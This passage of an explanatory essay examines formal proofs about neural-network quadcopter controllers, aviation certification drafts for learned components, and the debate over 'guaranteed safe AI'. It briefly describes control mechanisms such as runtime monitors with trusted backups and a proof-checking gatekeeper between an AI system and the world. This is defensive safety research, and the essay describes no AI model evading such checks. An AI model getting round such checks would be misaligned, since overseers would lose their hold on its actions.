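### Carrying doubt about the model into the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this doubt. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

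(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001, the model fails to cover the drone's motion in at most one control step in a thousand. Over the QUAD benchmark's 50 steps, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal without colliding is 0.999^50, or 95.1%. Sixty test flights, all successful, would give nearly the same figure with 95% confidence. For a five-minute flight of 3,000 control steps, the guaranteed probability falls to 5%.

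The formula is conservative, since a small error in one step rarely causes a crash. It assumes that the limit ε applies in each step regardless of what happened before. Without that assumption, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which is almost the same for 50 steps.

Finding ε is harder. To match the assurance from 3,000 clean flights, the total model risk must be at most 1 in 1,000, so for a flight of 50 steps ε must be at most 0.00002. By the same 3/N rule, showing this from recordings takes about 150,000 steps without a mismatch, or 3,000 flights. If test flights are the only evidence for the model, a proof about a single policy therefore doesn't reduce the number of flights needed.

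Proofs save test flights when engineers move to a new policy. Flights of an old policy are weak evidence about a new one, but engineers can still use the recorded steps to check how well the model predicts the drone's motion. Testing ten policies separately would take 30,000 flights, while 3,000 might be enough to support ten proofs, provided the new policies keep to states and commands that the recordings cover. Control steps from the same flight share the same wind and battery, so 150,000 of them provide less evidence than 150,000 independent ones.

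### What aviation standards ask for

For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. No test programme can show directly that a system meets this target, so aviation standards also regulate how engineers develop and check the system. For conventional software, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard DO-178C, already allows developers to use formal proof in place of some tests.

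Learned components fit these standards badly. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have had a joint committee on the problem since 2019, which includes regulators. Their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that existing rules expect people to design software that other people can read. The rules also expect them to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a weight in a neural network.

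The committee's draft standard covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but its first issue has two strict limits:

- The network must learn by supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and stay fixed in service. Reinforcement learning has to wait for a second issue.
- The component's development assurance level, which reflects how bad the effects of a failure could be, must be C or lower. Level C is for "major" failures, which may cause injuries. Failures that could kill people belong to levels A and B.

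Many of the policies in the earlier sections would not meet the first limit because they come from reinforcement learning. Verisig's policy probably would, because it imitates a model-predictive controller. But the second limit excludes any drone that could kill someone if its policy failed, and a proof would be most valuable for those drones.

In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on the draft and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE lists an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

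The presentation describes the standard's approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted error rates, which suits statistical tests better than proofs about every case. It doesn't mention formal verification, but a proof could presumably help the developer meet some of the standard's objectives, such as limiting unintended behaviour.

Outside aviation, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The quality of this evidence depends on whether the proof is sound, whether the tool is qualified and whether the verified model corresponds to the system as built. Quadcopter proofs have known weaknesses in both the tools and the models. CORA once computed sets that missed some simulated flights, and the QUAD equations leave out effects that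 every real drone has.

### World model, specification and verifier

Proofs about drones also come up in a wider dispute over how to make AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can never give enough assurance for AI systems that could do serious harm, because testers may miss the failures that matter. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

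They propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods with three components. All three exist in the quadcopter proofs:

| Component | Purpose | In a quadcopter proof |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings | Equations of motion, timing of commands, disturbance set |
| Specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Reach-avoid property |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | CORA, POLAR or a similar tool |

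Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. On their 0-to-10 scale for the verifier, a standard set of tests is at level 2. A sound proof is at level 9, and reaches level 10 only if it is short enough for a person to read and check. A successful run of a sound reachability tool would be at level 9.

The reach-avoid property matches level 3 of 7 on the scale for specifications, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing such rules is routine for controllers, such as those in drones. Writing them is much harder for a system such as a chatbot, because someone would have to define "harmful" advice.

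The world model is the weakest of the three. It seems close to level 3 out of 5, the level for models that experts have fully audited. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models to reach level 4 or 5, but level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, and QUAD's equations without a disturbance set don't meet that requirement.

The framework also includes monitoring during use, with a trusted backup taking over if observations contradict the world model. The system may also run for only a limited time before it needs a new proof. The onboard filters described in the previous section already work much like this, with a braking manoeuvre as the backup.

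### Do drones count against the idea?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, points out that nobody sells drones with a proof that they cannot crash. Dickson argues that such a proof would be very valuable, so examples should already exist if it were practical. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and cites the Perseverance Mars lander as a comparison. Its engineers formally verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the lander would land.

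The quadcopter results fit this description well. The strongest result for a twelve-variable model covers five seconds of flight in still air. The lack of sales is weaker evidence, because most small drones need no airworthiness certificate in the United States or the European Union, which leaves manufacturers little reason to pay for a proof even where one is possible.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature. The over-approximations in quadcopter proofs work the same way. The proofs also start from a set of possible states, so they don't depend on knowing the exact initial state. This answers the objection that models are always approximate, but leaves open whether a particular disturbance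 set is large enough.

Ammann also defends short horizons. If a trusted backup can always take over in time, as in the onboard filters, the proof has to cover only about the next two steps of the untrusted controller. For drones this is probably the strongest reply, although it applies only to avoiding collisions, not to reaching the goal.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a broader objection in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024). "Safety is a system property", Hatfield-Dodds writes, and the system includes the people and institutions around the technology. A proof can therefore remain valid even when the drone is unsafe. For example, a drone can satisfy its reach-avoid property and still hurt someone standing in the goal region. An operator may also load an old map, or a mechanic may fit a heavier battery.

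A quadcopter proof is conditional on its model, and a monitor can check that condition during flight by comparing the drone's measured state with the computed sets. This check is useful only if the drone still has time to brake or land when the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds, who supports research on formal methods as one approach among several, considers monitoring during use an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if one really believed there was a guarantee. That seems too strong for a guarantee that depends on a model. But "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for something that needs this much backup, as another commenter who works on the framework concedes.

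Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both works, answers that engineers in every field already use simplified models of a complicated world. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. Omohundro also accepts that any security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers. The main argument for proof is that powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever weaknesses remain, so a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe.

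This argument applies to some drones more than others. Omohundro notes that ordinary probability is enough for uncertainties that no adversary can influence. A drone that inspects crops mostly has to cope with weather, so thousands of test flights may be adequate evidence. If an attacker can interfere with a drone's sensors or send another drone after it, tests are much less informative.

Quadcopter policies are small enough to analyse directly, so successful proofs about them are little evidence that the same methods would work on large AI models. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of large models "completely intractable" to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees. Omohundro's solution is a gatekeeper, a simple program between the AI system and the world. The AI system must supply a proof with each proposed action or control program, and the gatekeeper lets the proposal through only if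 the proof is correct. Drone filters resemble the gatekeeper, but they compute the reachable sets themselves.

The two sides have a bet about a simpler physical object, a mechanical lock. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing one with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that no such verified design, with at least three working copies, would exist by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started. Another participant said that much of the difficulty lies in defining what counts as picking a lock.

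### When AI writes the proofs

Critics of formal verification have long pointed to its cost, and Ammann called the work highly labour-intensive in early 2025. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this. A language model may write invalid proofs, but a proof checker, itself a small verified program, rejects them, and the model has to try again.

Formal proofs now take far less work to write. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original published proof ran to 129 pages. The AI model Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

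The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs, written by Claude, total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude still found bugs that had gone undetected for years, which shows what proofs can add to tests.

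Claude's no-crash proofs for software have limits much like those of a quadcopter proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs, each for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that a library computes the right answer.

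The choice of processor may soon matter less. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

The effort of writing proofs is therefore no longer a strong argument against formally verifying software, and it was never the main problem for quadcopters, because tools such as CORA compute the QUAD proof automatically. When these tools fail, it is usually because the reachable sets they compute are too loose. A language model that writes proofs doesn't directly tighten those sets, although it might help researchers find better methods.

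AI systems that make proofs easier to produce could also help to prove the control rule that VerSAILLE would need for a quadcopter. They could verify the software that runs on the drone and the code of the reachability tools, where errors are a serious concern for anyone who has to qualify a tool.

Specifications would remain a problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) provide some evidence for this. They audited a benchmark in which AI systems write programs together with proofs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although its creators had accepted every one. Even a correct proof doesn't show that a system behaves as intended if the specification is wrong. QUAD's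 requirement has a similar gap because it ignores sideways drift.

The audit also supports a more hopeful view, because Sosso and colleagues used AI agents to find the errors. Ammann had expected AI to help in this way, by producing counterexamples that reveal gaps in a specification or a world model, while people keep control of both.

The physical model is harder to fix. Manufacturers build processors to follow a written instruction set, so a proof about software starts from a nearly exact description of the machine. Even then, the hardware can depart from its description. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows, which no correct instruction should do. No comparably exact description exists for a quadcopter, whose behaviour changes with payload, battery and weather. AI could propose better equations from flight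 data, but engineers would still need recorded flights to measure how often those equations are wrong.
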